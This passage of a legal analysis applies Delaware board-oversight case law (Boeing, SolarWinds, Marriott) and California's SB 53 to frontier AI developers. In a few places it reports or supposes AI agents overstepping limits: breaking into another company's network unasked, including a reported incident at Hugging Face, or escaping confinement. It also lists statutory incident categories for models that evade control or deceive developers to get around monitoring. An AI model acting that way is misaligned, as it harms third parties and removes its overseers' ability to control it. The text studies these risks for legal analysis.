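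The directors of such a developer would have good counterarguments. Zurn described *Marchand* as a case about "regulatory compliance risk", and she defined a red flag as evidence of "corporate misconduct". The press had accused Boeing of hiding information from regulators as well as building a dangerous plane. Aircraft safety was also heavily regulated, so Zurn never had to consider a deadly product that no law covered.

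*Boeing* therefore does not establish a duty to monitor unregulated danger. It is more useful to stockholders once a binding law regulates a product's safety. Zurn's reasoning suggests that the board must then try to learn whether the product is dangerous, not just whether the company has met the regulator's requirements.

### Complex products

A director needs no special training to understand a positive listeria test, but the danger in MCAS was harder to see because it came from a combination of decisions, including the use of one sensor, the change in 2016, the gaps in the manuals and the assumption about how fast pilots would react. Zurn expected the directors to have a system through which people who understood the flaw could tell them about it, not to find it themselves. Complexity is therefore a poor excuse under the first prong, since directors who cannot judge a product themselves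 depend even more on such reports.

A frontier model is harder to assess than an airplane in some ways. Boeing's engineers designed MCAS for one purpose, and investigators could trace the crashes to it. AI developers train a model and then test it to find out what it can do, and they often cannot trace its behavior to a particular part. Aircraft engineers had an established principle that no single failure should cause a whole system to fail, and in 2015 one of them asked in writing whether the 737 MAX was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. AI developers have fewer such standards, so people can more easily disagree in good faith about a worrying test result. That would make a second-prong claim harder to win, unless something as unmistakable as a crash had already happened.

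Boeing also saved time by presenting the 737 MAX as a variation on an existing plane, so it needed FAA certification only for the changes. A developer that called a new model a minor update to skip some safety tests would take a similar risk, because a small change can make an old assumption unsafe.

### The settlement

The two sides announced a settlement on November 5, 2021, two months after Zurn's ruling, and she approved it the following February. The directors' insurers agreed to pay Boeing $237.5 million, less the stockholders' legal costs, according to Boeing's *Summary Notice of Pendency of Derivative Action* (2021). Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* put the legal fees requested at nearly $30 million. In *Statements on Proposed Settlement of Boeing Lawsuit* (2021), FPPA, a Colorado pension fund that helped lead the suit, called the settlement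 the largest recovery on a *Caremark* claim in Delaware's courts. It was only about 1 percent of the $22.5 billion that the crashes cost Boeing, according to Montgomery's *Chancery OKs Record $237.5M Boeing 737 Max Damage Deal* (2022).

Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a page by one of the stockholders' law firms, lists the changes Boeing agreed to make:

- add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and keep at least three directors with such a background,
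- require in its bylaws that different people serve as chief executive and chair of the board,
- have its chief safety and compliance officers report to the board's safety committee,
- run an ombudsperson program for five years to hear employees' safety concerns, and
- publish information about its safety programs.

These terms closely follow Zurn's findings, though the ombudsperson reports to the chief safety officer, not the board. Boeing had already created the safety committee in August 2019.

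The case settled before trial, so no court decided whether the directors had acted in bad faith. Zurn had already dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, some of whom knew far more about MCAS than the board did, because the stockholders had not explained why the board could not be trusted to sue them. She also dismissed a claim over Muilenburg's departure, which had left him with unvested shares worth about $38.6 million, because the board could reasonably have wanted to avoid a public fight.

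### The inference from silence

Before suing, the stockholders used their inspection rights to obtain more than 44,100 documents from Boeing, totaling over 630,000 pages. Zurn wrote that if these documents contained no information clearing the directors, she could reasonably infer that such information "does not exist". A company has good reason to hand over documents that help its directors, so if none shows a director asking for more information about MCAS, probably no director asked in writing. No minutes or agendas between November 2018 and March 2019 mention grounding the plane, and Zurn accepted that the board had not considered it before the second crash. At the hearing, Boeing's lawyer conceded that he could not point to a written rule requiring management to bring safety problems to the board.

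The inference can be wrong. Nobody kept minutes of the optional call on November 23, but Muilenburg's talking points for it included an explanation of MCAS and the planned software fix. If he used them, the directors heard more than the formal record suggests. Zurn considered the talking points and the directors' other exhibits, and concluded that they supported the stockholders. The directors could have disputed that at a trial by testifying about what was said on the call. Redacting less could also have helped them, since Boeing had blacked out the entire legal memo on the crash.

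### Inspection rights since 2025

Stockholders can no longer count on getting so many documents. Delaware courts had gradually given them access to emails and text messages (Cooley, *Delaware Amends Section 220*, 2025). In March 2025 the legislature amended Section 220 of the corporation statute, which governs inspections, to limit stockholders mainly to a list of formal records. The list includes the minutes and materials of board and committee meetings but not informal emails (Holmes, Crough and colleagues, *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands*, 2025).

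A court can order more in two situations. If the company lacks certain listed records, such as board minutes, the court can order it to produce their "functional equivalent". The court can also order other specific records if the stockholder shows a "compelling need" and proves by clear and convincing evidence that those records are necessary. Before the amendment, the stockholder only had to show that the records were more likely than not necessary.

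Under the amended Section 220, Boeing's stockholders could probably still make most of their first-prong case, because it rested on minutes, committee papers and presentations that left out airplane safety. Mondaq's *Delaware's New DGCL Section 220 Amendments* lists board minutes without the three-year limit that applies to minutes of stockholder meetings. This matters because Boeing's board approved the 737 MAX eight years before the first suit. The November 23 call had no minutes, but a court might order Boeing to produce the talking points instead.

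Evidence of what individual directors knew would be harder to get. Collins emailed his proposal to Calhoun, so a stockholder would now have to show a compelling need for a message that he or she might not know existed. Muilenburg's updates to the whole board could be easier to get, because a judge might treat them as board materials. The change could therefore hurt second-prong claims more than first-prong claims, because second-prong claims depend more on how directors reacted to a particular warning.

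The amendment should also limit what a judge can infer from gaps in the record. If the minutes never mention safety, a judge can still infer that the board did not discuss it. But a lack of helpful emails proves little if the company never had to look for them. The amendment also makes everything the company produces part of any later complaint, so directors can show the judge passages that the stockholder left out. Holmes and colleagues expect this to help directors particularly in oversight cases. It will help most where the full record is good. Boeing's directors had already given Zurn 88 exhibits, and she thought the exhibits supported the stockholders.

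Stockholders can still obtain an inspection fairly easily. In July 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed a ruling that denied one to an Amazon stockholder investigating possible antitrust violations. It called the required showing the "lowest possible burden of proof under Delaware law", and said that government investigations and lawsuits can meet it once they have advanced beyond untested allegations. Earlier that year Vice Chancellor Laster accepted as evidence news articles that relied on anonymous sources and came from reputable publications. A stockholder of an AI developer could therefore probably inspect the board's minutes after a serious investigation into whether the company had broken a safety law.

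The stockholder might also be able to read the directors' messages, depending on how the board works. In 2019, before the amendment, the Delaware Supreme Court let a stockholder of the software company Palantir inspect emails because the company had conducted corporate business by email instead of in more traditional ways. Under the provision on functional equivalents, a stockholder could make a similar argument against an AI developer whose directors keep no minutes and use a group chat to decide whether to release a model.

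## SolarWinds: a critical risk that no binding law governed

Detailed regulations cover ice cream, drug trials and airplanes, so the judges in *Marchand*, *Clovis* and *Boeing* never had to decide what directors must do about a danger that no statute addresses. In September 2022, Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed a suit over a Russian hack of the software company SolarWinds. His ruling in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund, et al. v. Mike Bingle, et al* (2022) is the nearest precedent for a claim over model safety where no statute applies. Glasscock accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical for companies like SolarWinds and thought the board's oversight of it looked far from ideal in hindsight, but he found no bad faith.

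### The compromised update

SolarWinds, a Delaware corporation, sold network management software to large companies and government agencies. Its main product, Orion, needed access to customers' systems to work. According to the stockholders, hackers got into SolarWinds' system for building Orion as early as January 2019 and hid malicious code in Orion's updates. Customers who installed a routine update also installed the code, which the hackers used to steal emails and other confidential information.

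SolarWinds learned of the attack in December 2020. It said up to 18,000 customers were affected, and the stockholders listed the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security among the victims. The company's shares fell almost 40 percent.

The company's security had been poor. It used the password "solarwinds123" from as early as 2017 until November 2019, and an outsider reported this to its technology staff. The stockholders also alleged that SolarWinds had cut its spending on security and told customers to turn off antivirus scanning and firewalls so that Orion would run.

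Two board committees were responsible for cybersecurity after SolarWinds went public in October 2018. In February 2019 executives briefed one of them, the nominating and corporate governance committee. They said the risk was serious because the company had access to so many customers' systems, and that it had used its security incident procedure 94 times in 2018. Two months later the committee added cybersecurity to its charter. It planned another discussion, apparently for January 2020, but never held it.

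The audit committee may have discussed cybersecurity once, in April 2020. SolarWinds produced the minutes of that meeting only after the stockholders had sued, and Glasscock said the minutes would not change the result. In the 26 months between the stock offering and the discovery of the attack, neither committee reported to the full board on cybersecurity, and the full board never discussed it.

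### Why the directors won

Glasscock considered the three examples of bad faith from *Disney*. The stockholders had not argued that the directors were acting against the company's interests, so the remaining examples were intent to break the law and conscious disregard of a known duty.

For the first of these, the stockholders needed a law. The best they could find was guidance from 2018, in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said that companies must have effective controls over their cybersecurity disclosures and that such controls work best when directors know about the risks. Glasscock read this as guidance on what to tell investors. It set no binding rule on how companies had to protect their systems. The New York Stock Exchange, which listed SolarWinds' shares, had published a cybersecurity guide for directors, but the stockholders did not allege that the guide was binding.

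An AI developer's directors could make the same distinction. A law that requires a developer to describe its safety testing accurately does not necessarily require the tests to be good. If the developer publishes an honest account of weak tests, a stockholder may have trouble identifying a law that the developer broke.

The stockholders argued more fully that the directors had consciously disregarded a duty. Glasscock assumed, without deciding, that the directors had a known duty to deal with cybersecurity, and asked whether they had ignored red flags. He did not count the February 2019 briefing as one, because it described a general threat and included no request for the board to act. If anything, it showed the committee doing its job. A former security strategist had warned executives in 2017 and later resigned, complaining that they had not made the changes he wanted. But his warning came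 before the stock offering, and the stockholders did not allege that the board had heard about it. Glasscock took the password more seriously, calling it "farcical", but nobody had told the directors about that either.

Glasscock rejected what he considered the stockholders' stronger argument, that the directors' ignorance suggested the company had no real reporting system, because the two committees were not shams. He treated their choices about what to discuss and what to pass on to the full board as business judgments. The stockholders had not identified anything the committee members knew and should have reported, or anything the board could have done to prevent the attack. The 26 months also included the company's adjustment to public ownership and the start of the pandemic. Directors outside the committees should perhaps have worried about the silence, but failing to ask for a report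 was at most careless, and SolarWinds' charter protected them from paying damages for carelessness.

This is a generous reading of the record, because SolarWinds' board differed from Blue Bell's mainly in having received one briefing and changed a charter. Strine had insisted in *Marchand* on a system that informs the board, but SolarWinds' full board received no information about the company's main risk for more than two years. Glasscock could answer that a committee acts for the board, and that Blue Bell had no food safety committee.

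The absence of a statute also seems to have made Glasscock less willing to infer bad faith. He wrote that lacking a system for a particular risk does not by itself prove bad faith, especially when the risk lies outside positive law. He agreed that cybersecurity was critical to an online software company but did not infer bad faith from that, whereas Strine had inferred it from the importance of food safety. The lack of a safety statute could therefore help a frontier developer's directors even if a judge agreed that they had to monitor model safety.

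The stockholders appealed, and three justices of the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal on May 17, 2023. Their short order, *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2023), adopts Glasscock's reasons and adds none.

### What Glasscock did not decide

Directors could easily cite *SolarWinds* for more than it holds. Glasscock held that directors do not act in bad faith merely because functioning committees assigned to a critical risk report nothing about it for 26 months. The holding depends on no specific warning having reached the directors. Glasscock left open whether an oversight claim can ever rest on business risk alone, saying he could decide the case under the usual two prongs.

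He discussed that question anyway, noting that many Delaware opinions describe it as open and that no Delaware court had held directors liable solely for failing to monitor business risk. He could imagine the "extreme hypothetical" that Will later mentioned in *ProAssurance*, but did not describe it.

A plausible example at an AI developer is a board that tells its safety team to stop sending it test results about biological weapons. SolarWinds' directors might not have thought to ask for a report, whereas these directors would have chosen not to know. A judge could find that choice to be bad faith without deciding how much risk the company was entitled to take.

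Glasscock also doubted whether directors could be liable for harm caused by outside criminals such as hackers, because stockholders have to plead a sufficient connection between the harm and what the board did or failed to do. He thought this requirement might explain why oversight cases usually involve lawbreaking by the company, which directors can at least try to control. He left this question open too. Because he did not rely on either remark to dismiss the case, the Delaware Supreme Court's order does not settle either question.

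### Marriott: a knowing breach is still necessary

The stockholders who sued over a data breach at Marriott could cite many laws. Marriott had bought the hotel company Starwood in September 2016, without knowing that hackers had been in Starwood's reservation database since July 2014. On November 30, 2018, Marriott announced that the breach had exposed personal information on up to 500 million guests, including passport numbers and payment card details. Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2021) dismissed the suit against the directors in *Firemen’s Retirement System of St. Louis v. Sorenson*.

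Marriott's board paid far more attention to cybersecurity than SolarWinds' board did. It ranked cybersecurity as the company's greatest risk in 2016 and regularly heard reports on it. In February 2017 the directors learned that Starwood did not require its hotels to follow the payment card industry's security standard. The stockholders argued that the directors therefore knew about lawbreaking, but card companies had written the standard and imposed it through contracts, so violating it did not violate positive law. The stockholders also argued that the board had ignored a red flag, but management had presented a plan to fix the problems. Will thought the plan had probably moved too slowly, but moving too slowly is not bad faith.

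The remaining claims involved real statutes. The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices and expects companies to take reasonable care of customers' data. The stockholders did not allege that the directors knew what the FTC required or knew that Marriott was falling short. A British regulator had fined Marriott £18.4 million under Europe's data protection law, but nothing in the complaint suggested that the directors had knowingly allowed the violation.

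The stockholders also cited the laws of 31 states and territories that require companies to notify people whose data has been stolen, and alleged that Marriott had waited 83 days to do so. A federal court had already let customers sue the company under two of those laws, Maryland's and Michigan's. Will replied that the customers had not sued the directors, and that the stockholders had not alleged that anyone told the directors about the notification laws. The directors learned on September 18 about malware in the database, but Marriott did not discover until November 19 that files on its system contained guests' personal information. It told the public 11 days later.

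A law against late reporting would therefore not be enough for stockholders to sue the directors of an AI developer. They would also have to show when the directors learned the facts that required a report. A director who hears that a model behaved strangely in a test may not yet know that anything reportable has happened.

This seems to reward directors for knowing as little as possible about the law. The first prong limits that advantage, because a board with no way to learn whether the company complies with its most important safety law looks much like Blue Bell's. Marriott's board was safe from such a claim because it had an audit committee, outside consultants and yearly risk reports.

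Will called cybersecurity a "central compliance risk", and 11 months later Glasscock called it a peculiar kind of business risk. Both descriptions can be right, because laws required Marriott to protect guests' data and to notify people after a theft, but SolarWinds' stockholders found no law about how the company had to protect the system it used to build software. Model safety could be split in the same way, so that reporting an incident is a compliance matter and deciding whether to release a model remains a business judgment.

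Marriott's stockholders also lost a claim that the board should have investigated Starwood's security before buying it, because they sued more than three years after the purchase closed. They had asked to inspect Marriott's records within that time, but Will held that the request alone did not extend the time to sue. Stockholders who suspect that a board recklessly approved a dangerous model could likewise lose their claim if they wait to sue until they have finished reviewing the company's records.

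### The status of AI guidance and promises

Much of what AI developers have agreed to do about safety resembles the stock exchange's guide more than a statute. Neither the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary risk framework nor a developer's own safety policy is positive law unless a statute makes it binding. California's SB 53 does this for the safety frameworks that large frontier developers must publish.

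In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), developers also committed to internal and external red-teaming, in which people try to make a model do something harmful. They intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect, so they did not regard the commitments themselves as regulations.

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and xAI founder Elon Musk signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, an accord with President Donald Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, Associated Press, 2026) describes its main terms. Each company is to adopt "robust internal controls", hire an independent external auditor to assess them, and set up a board committee to evaluate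 its internal and external auditors' reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not positive law. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) adds that the accord names no auditors. Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) welcomes it in many ways but describes it as a voluntary step toward self-regulation. The signers wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into laws "over time", which would be unnecessary if the steps were already legally binding.

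A company could still break the law by breaking its promise. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, argues that the FTC can enforce commitments like these. The likely theory is deception, since a developer that falsely says an independent auditor checks its controls has misled its customers. That would violate the federal ban on deceptive practices, not the accord. Whether the FTC would bring such a case is less certain. Duball noted that Trump omitted the agency when he listed those that would deal with misuse of AI.

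Even if the FTC did act, stockholders would have to plead that the directors knew the company was breaking the law, which Marriott's stockholders did not do. That would be easier if the company had made a specific promise, such as to hire an auditor, than a vague one, such as to maintain robust controls, because directors could keep disputing whether the controls were robust.

### How voluntary documents can be used as evidence

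Guidance and promises can help stockholders show that a risk was mission critical. Glasscock mentioned the SEC's guidance and the exchange's guide just before he said that cybersecurity was critical for online software companies, even though the stockholders could not use either document to show a violation of law. The White House accord could do the same for model safety, because a director could hardly call safety a minor technical matter after the chief executive had promised the president that a board committee would oversee it.

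Such documents can also show what directors knew. Mark Zuckerberg, who chairs Meta's board, signed the accord. According to Duball, Anthropic warned in its prospectus for selling shares to the public that its models' ability to act autonomously could increase the potential for harm. Statements like these, made before a disaster, would be better evidence than the Boeing director's message about quality. If a developer promised a board committee and never created one, and a disaster followed, stockholders could argue that the directors had known for months what they were supposed to do. They would still need to persuade a judge that the directors consciously neglected a duty to the company, because breaking a promise to the White House is not automatically disloyal.

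The same papers can help the defense. SolarWinds disclosed in its proxy statements that a committee monitored cybersecurity, and Glasscock relied on those statements as evidence that the board had assigned the job. A developer that sets up the committee described in the accord and gives it real work will probably defeat a claim that it had no reporting system. Creating the committee would not be an admission that earlier oversight had failed. SolarWinds formed a technology and cybersecurity committee a month after it discovered the attack, and Glasscock refused to hold that against the directors.

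But a committee that reads auditors' reports cannot use the defense that worked for SolarWinds' board, which was that nobody had told it about the password. An auditor's finding that employees can switch off a model's safeguards without approval would be specific to the company, and the directors would have it in writing. If they ignored it, their main remaining defense would be that the finding did not point to anything illegal, which most Delaware judges have so far treated as a good argument.

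### An outside attacker or the company's own model

In both hacking cases, an outsider committed the crime. Will wrote that Marriott was "the victim of an illegal act rather than the perpetrator", and Glasscock wrote that the same was true of SolarWinds. An AI developer's directors could also argue that their company was a victim if spies stole a model and used it to attack a power grid. Stockholders would have to explain how the board was responsible for a theft that the company had tried to prevent.

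Misuse by a customer is harder to classify. A terrorist who uses a released model to make a weapon is an outside criminal, like the SolarWinds hackers. But SolarWinds never meant to distribute the hackers' code, whereas the developer chose to release the model and may have tested it for this danger. The directors could reply that SolarWinds' product also carried the attack into customers' systems, and Glasscock still regarded the company as a victim. That reply would be weakest if the board had seen tests in which the model gave useful help with weapons.

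The comparison mostly fails when the model itself causes the harm. Suppose a developer runs a model as an agent, which carries out computer tasks with little supervision, and the agent breaks into another company's network without being told to. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Such a case involves no outside criminal. The developer built the agent, ran it and decided what it could reach, so its position is closer to Boeing's with MCAS than to Marriott's. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, has objected to language that makes agents sound like independent culprits. According to Zweifel-Keegan, he compared an agent to a tool that does what someone tells it to. That analogy fits less well when an agent does something nobody asked for, but blaming the agent would not make the developer its victim.

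Stockholders would still have to connect the harm to the board. A company could lose control of an agent even if its board had received careful reports on how the company confines its agents. Directors who had never asked about confinement, or who had heard about earlier escapes and done nothing, would be more exposed to a claim.

The stockholders might also find that no one had broken the law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are poorly suited to AI agents, Zweifel-Keegan reported. The main federal hacking statute applies to a person who intentionally gains access to a computer. If nobody at the developer intended the break-in, the company could do enormous damage without violating that statute, and its directors could again argue that the stockholders had identified no positive law the company had broken. Stockholders would have a better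 case if a statute required the developer to take specific precautions, whether or not anyone intended the harm.

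## California's SB 53: which duties a frontier developer can break

SolarWinds' stockholders could find no binding law on how the company had to protect its software. Stockholders of AI developers have been able to look for violations of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) since it took effect on January 1, 2026. The Act requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report certain incidents to the state. A developer can still release a dangerous model without breaking the Act if it follows its plan, publishes the required reports and tells the truth about the danger.

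### Which developers the Act covers

The Act applies to developers of frontier models, which the enacted text defines as general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A cluster of 25,000 advanced chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would need nearly four months to do that many. Operations used in later fine-tuning also count, so a developer can cross the threshold by improving a model it already has.

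A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model it intends to be this large. The Act does not seem to cover a business that only adapts someone else's frontier model, unless the business's own computing exceeds the threshold.

A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google clearly qualify, and xAI has to count SpaceX's revenue as well as its own. A startup with heavy funding but little revenue might not qualify. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell. If such a company trained a model above the threshold, it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, and it would have far fewer duties. If its revenue for the year then passed $500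 million in December, it would need a published framework in January.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of these things:

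- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon,
- carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or done something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, or
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people could easily find from a source other than another AI model. It also excludes falls in share value, so losses to a developer's own investors do not count as a catastrophe. The Act gives stockholders little help with dangers such as a model giving thousands of patients bad medical advice, which would probably fall outside the definition because the harm would not come from a single incident of a listed kind.

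### The duties

| Duty | Who owes it | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it | Large frontier developers | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Before or at release |
| Send the state summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
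| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers; large ones also may not mislead about following their frameworks | Always |
| Do not silence or punish certain employees who report dangers or violations | All frontier developers; large ones must also offer an anonymous channel | Anonymous reports reach directors every quarter |

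### Following a published framework

A large frontier developer's framework must cover ten topics. These include how the developer decides that a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews both before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. The framework must also describe the internal governance meant to ensure the developer does this.

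A developer violates the Act if it publishes no framework or leaves out a required topic, but failing to follow the framework is more dangerous for directors. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside evaluators will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and executives release a model before the evaluators have finished. That release would only have broken a promise in 2025, but it now violates California law. If the directors knew about the promise and approved the release anyway, stockholders could rely on *Massey*.

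A framework becomes binding without any agency's approval, unlike Clovis's trial protocol. The Act does not require a board committee or regular safety briefings for directors, but a developer that writes these into its framework has a legal duty to provide them.

### Reports to the public and the state

Every frontier developer must publish a short report on matters such as the model's intended uses when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must also summarize in the report their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. Most already publish such information in a system card, a document about a model's abilities and safety tests, and the Act accepts that format. A large developer could break this duty by leaving out a bad result or by publishing the report a week after releasing the model.

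A developer could also decide that an update is too small to need a report. Gallagher describes a possible example in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. On February 12, 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6 percent on a benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3, so the earlier safety evaluations applied, and later added that it had also run new ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had already been running on that model. If Google had only updated Gemini 3, its duty to publish a report would depend on whether the modification was substantial. The Act leaves each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides that.

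Developers need not publish a report on a model they use only internally, but large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A failure to send a summary should be easy to prove. But the duty covers only assessments that exist, so a developer that never assessed a model would have nothing to summarize. The attorney general would then have to show that the developer had broken its own framework, which must explain how it assesses internal risk.

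Incident reports go to the same office. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
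- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to make it do so, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

If a foreign spy agency copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first category. Lawmakers narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm, according to the official bill analysis *SB 53* (2025) by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The deception category requires no injury, but a developer and its critics could easily disagree about whether the danger had materially increased.

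The 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident, so dates would matter as much as they did in *Marriott*. Stockholders could not get the developer's incident reports or internal-use summaries from the state, because the Act exempts both from California's public records law. But if management had shown these documents to the board, stockholders could ask to inspect them as board materials.

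### Truthful statements

A developer would violate the Act if it issued a press release saying that its model cannot help anyone make a nerve agent when its own tests showed that the model could. The Act excuses a false statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances.

A company can therefore violate this rule without its directors acting in bad faith. If an executive sincerely but unreasonably tells the public that a model is safe, the company has broken the law, but a board that believed the same thing has not knowingly broken it. Directors who read the test results before approving the statement would find it much harder to say they believed it.

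The Act lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted text for five years. A redaction may therefore hide a bad result from the public, but the developer would still have the original if investigators asked for it.

### Whistleblowers and the board

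The Act protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a violation of the Act, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A developer could not fire a safety researcher for sending test results to the attorney general to report either one, or use a severance agreement to prevent the report. The researcher could sue, and once they had shown that the report contributed to the firing, the developer would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

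Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized late amendments that narrowed SB 53's whistleblower protection. Lawmakers removed contractors from it, and employees outside safety work must rely on an older California statute that protects people who report violations of law. An engineer outside safety work may therefore have less protection for reporting a serious danger that breaks no law than for reporting a missed filing.

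Large frontier developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report these problems inside the company. Officers and directors must receive the reports and the company's responses at least once a quarter, except for anyone a report accuses of wrongdoing. This may be the most important provision in the Act for oversight claims. Nobody had to tell Blue Bell's directors what inspectors had found, and SolarWinds' directors never learned about the password. But if a safety researcher uses the channel to report that the company skipped a test its framework requires, the directors must receive that report within about three months. The report would concern their own company and point to a violation of positive law, so even a judge who followed *ProAssurance* would probably count it as a red flag.

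Stockholders could also use the absence of reports. Suppose management kept the complaints to itself and the directors never asked why a quarter had passed without a report. Management would have broken the law by withholding them, but the directors might only have been careless, unless they knew that the Act entitled them to regular reports and chose not to ask.

### Penalties

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it:

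- fails to publish or send a required document,
- makes a false or misleading statement that the Act forbids,
- fails to report an incident, or
- fails to comply with its own framework.

Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty. The Act has no rule for counting violations, so one unsafe release might count once or several times. Gallagher doubts the penalty would deter a company like OpenAI, valued in the article at $730 billion.

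The penalty clause does not cover smaller frontier developers. A startup that lied about catastrophic risk would break the law but owe nothing under this clause, although the Act preserves remedies under other laws. Directors who ordered the lie could still be acting in bad faith, but stockholders would have more trouble showing that the company had lost money.

Stockholders of a large developer would have a similar problem if its only loss was a $1 million penalty, since a derivative suit could easily cost more. To recover the much larger cost of a disaster, they would have to connect the disaster to the violation. A late incident report cannot have caused the incident it describes, though it could have made later harm worse. Skipping a promised safety test before release is much easier to connect to what the model then did.

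### Why releasing a dangerous model can still be lawful

SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm, such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He said the bill would apply stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was being used in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose recommendations led to SB 53.

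The Assembly committee called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and said it set no particular standards for developers' disclosures. Before passing the bill, lawmakers weakened it further by dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

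Under SB 1047, stockholders could have argued that directors broke the law by releasing a model they knew was unreasonably dangerous. The directors would have replied that experts disagreed about the danger, and a Delaware judge would have had to consider how much risk was reasonable, which Chandler and Glasscock refused to do for banks. Under SB 53, a judge would mostly decide factual questions instead, such as whether a developer sent its summary. Stockholders therefore have fewer possible violations to look for than under SB 1047, but many of those violations would be easier to prove.

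SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk determines what large developers have to assess and disclose, but no provision penalizes a developer for creating too much of that risk. The text therefore does not support Brookings's broader reading, that the catastrophic risk standard creates "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate". In the Act's opening findings, the legislature wrote that it intended to create more transparency and that safety would also depend on developers "taking due care", but it did not make due care a duty. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) asks whether regulation that relies on disclosure can deal adequately with catastrophic risk.

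A board could therefore receive a report that a model gives expert help with biological weapons, publish an accurate summary, and release the model without violating SB 53, as long as the company's framework allowed the release. The directors would still need a defense under other laws, and stockholders could still argue that the board had ignored a mission-critical danger. But stockholders could not use SB 53 to argue that the release itself was illegal.

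### Vague frameworks and later amendments

Whether a release is lawful under SB 53 depends on the wording of the developer's framework. One developer might promise not to release any model that helps a novice make a dangerous virus until two outside laboratories have confirmed that its safeguards work. Another might promise to "consider evaluation results and apply appropriate mitigations". If both release the same model after the same alarming test, without that confirmation, probably only the first has broken the law. The more careful developer takes on more legal risk, so its lawyers have a reason to recommend vaguer wording.

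Anthropic may have responded to that incentive. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set out detailed conditions under which it would add safeguards or pause development. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law. According to Gallagher, this framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding mitigations to them, and the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. In February 2026 Anthropic removed that policy's central commitment to pause if it could not meet its safety thresholds. If Gallagher is right about the two documents, the change did not affect what SB 53 required of Anthropic. Gallagher draws on the Midas Project, a watchdog group that criticizes AI companies, so Anthropic might well describe its framework differently.

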